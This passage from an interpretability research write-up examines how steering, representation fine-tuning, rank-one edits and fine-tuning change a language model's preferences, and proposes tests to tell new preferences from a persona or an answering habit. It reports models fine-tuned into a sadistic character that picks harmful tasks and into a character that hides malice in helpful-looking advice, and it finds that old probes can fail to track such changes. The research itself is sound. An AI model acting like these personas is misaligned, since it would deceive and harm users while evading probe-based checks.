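A successful steering vector shows that later layers respond to a certain direction at certain tokens. For Gemma, this supports the claim that changing the activations at the task tokens in the middle layers changes which task the model chooses. If one constant vector gave a model a whole target ranking, including the right order for unseen outcomes, that would suggest the network already contained the ranking and the vector only activated it. A failure to steer shows much less, since Gilg and colleagues could read Qwen's utilities well but couldn't steer its choices.

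If representation fine-tuning gives the correct utilities to outcomes left out of training, the edited tokens must already carry the information needed for the target, in a form that a small linear function can use. The experiment needs a control with randomly assigned utilities. If the function fits the random utilities just as well on the training outcomes, its fit to the real target on those outcomes reflects the function's flexibility. A developer could also compare edits at the outcomes' tokens with edits at the end of the prompt to see where the information becomes available.

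We can infer from a successful rank-one weight edit that one input pattern and one output direction, at that matrix, are enough to produce the new choices. The old ranking could still have come from somewhere else. To argue that the matrix stores the preferences, a researcher would have to train equally strong edits at other matrices and show that they fail. The same kind of comparison for truthfulness in Alpaca found that edits elsewhere also worked. ROME supports a narrower inference than a trained edit because it solves for one case at a time.

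Supervised fine-tuning shows that the network can produce the target choices, but it gives the least information of the three methods about where preferences are stored, because it changes so many weights together. Comparing the weights before and after training shows where training changed them, but the original preferences may have depended on other weights.

Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 1,485 examples to act as a sadistic character, and the resulting model chose the harmful task 78% of the time. A new probe trained on this model predicted the character's utilities with a correlation of 0.71, compared with −0.10 for the original model's probe. In this case, fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model represents its preferences as well as their order.

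Smaller models trained with LoRA to play characters gave a different result. In eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe predicted each character's utilities better than the original model's utilities did. For a character trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, the character's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's utilities and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. The two experiments differ in model, size and training data, so they don't show which difference explains the conflicting results. A developer who fine-tunes a model towards target utilities therefore can't assume that the old probe will be reliable for checking the result.

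### New preferences, a new persona or a new habit

An edit could pass every forced-choice test and still leave the original preferences intact. The model might have learned to play a different character, or it might have learned which letter to give in answer to questions in this format.

The persona reading is plausible because a prompt alone can give a model a very different ranking. Training on a citizen assembly's votes could teach a model to act as a typical American voter whenever someone asks about policy. The experiments with favourite animals show that training can have such an effect, since the student's learned vector closely resembled the effect of the teacher's prompt. But Qwen's fine-tuned sadistic character didn't share the original model's probe direction, whereas Gemma's prompted evil persona partly did, which is evidence against this reading. If fine-tuning only selected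 an existing persona, we might expect similar sharing in both, though these are two different models.

The habit interpretation fits the rank-one calculation above, in which training the last layer links "the target favours option A" to the letter A without changing how the model evaluates either outcome. It also fits the citizen-assembly experiment, where the model's A/B answers moved towards the target but its open-ended answers matched its fitted utilities less often than before.

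The three readings predict different results in the tests below. No known study has run any of these tests on a model with installed target utilities.

| Test | New preferences | Selected persona | Answering habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers and donation advice | Follow the target | Follow the persona | Follow the original ranking |
| Unseen outcomes on which the target and the closest persona disagree | Follow the target | Follow the persona | No clear prediction |
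| Copying the outcomes' activations from the edited model into the original one | Original model moves towards the target | Original model moves towards the persona's ranking | No change |

For the second test, a developer could build a target that no familiar character would hold, such as left-wing utilities on health policy and right-wing ones on immigration, then train the model on some policies from each area and leave others out. A model that had only selected a familiar persona would tend to lean the same way in both areas. If the model followed the mixed target on all the policies, including those left out of training, it might have invented a new persona with those views, but this would predict nearly the same choices as having the target utilities.

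The third test distinguishes a changed evaluation from a changed answer most directly. In Gemma, it would target the outcomes' tokens in layers 17 to 26, where steering worked. A null result would be ambiguous, because the edited model might represent utilities in a way that the original model's later layers can't use. The researcher should therefore also copy activations at those tokens from the original model into the edited one. If this restores the original choices, the edit must have changed something at or before those tokens. If it doesn't, but copying only the final token's activation does, the edit probably acts when the model turns its evaluations into an answer.
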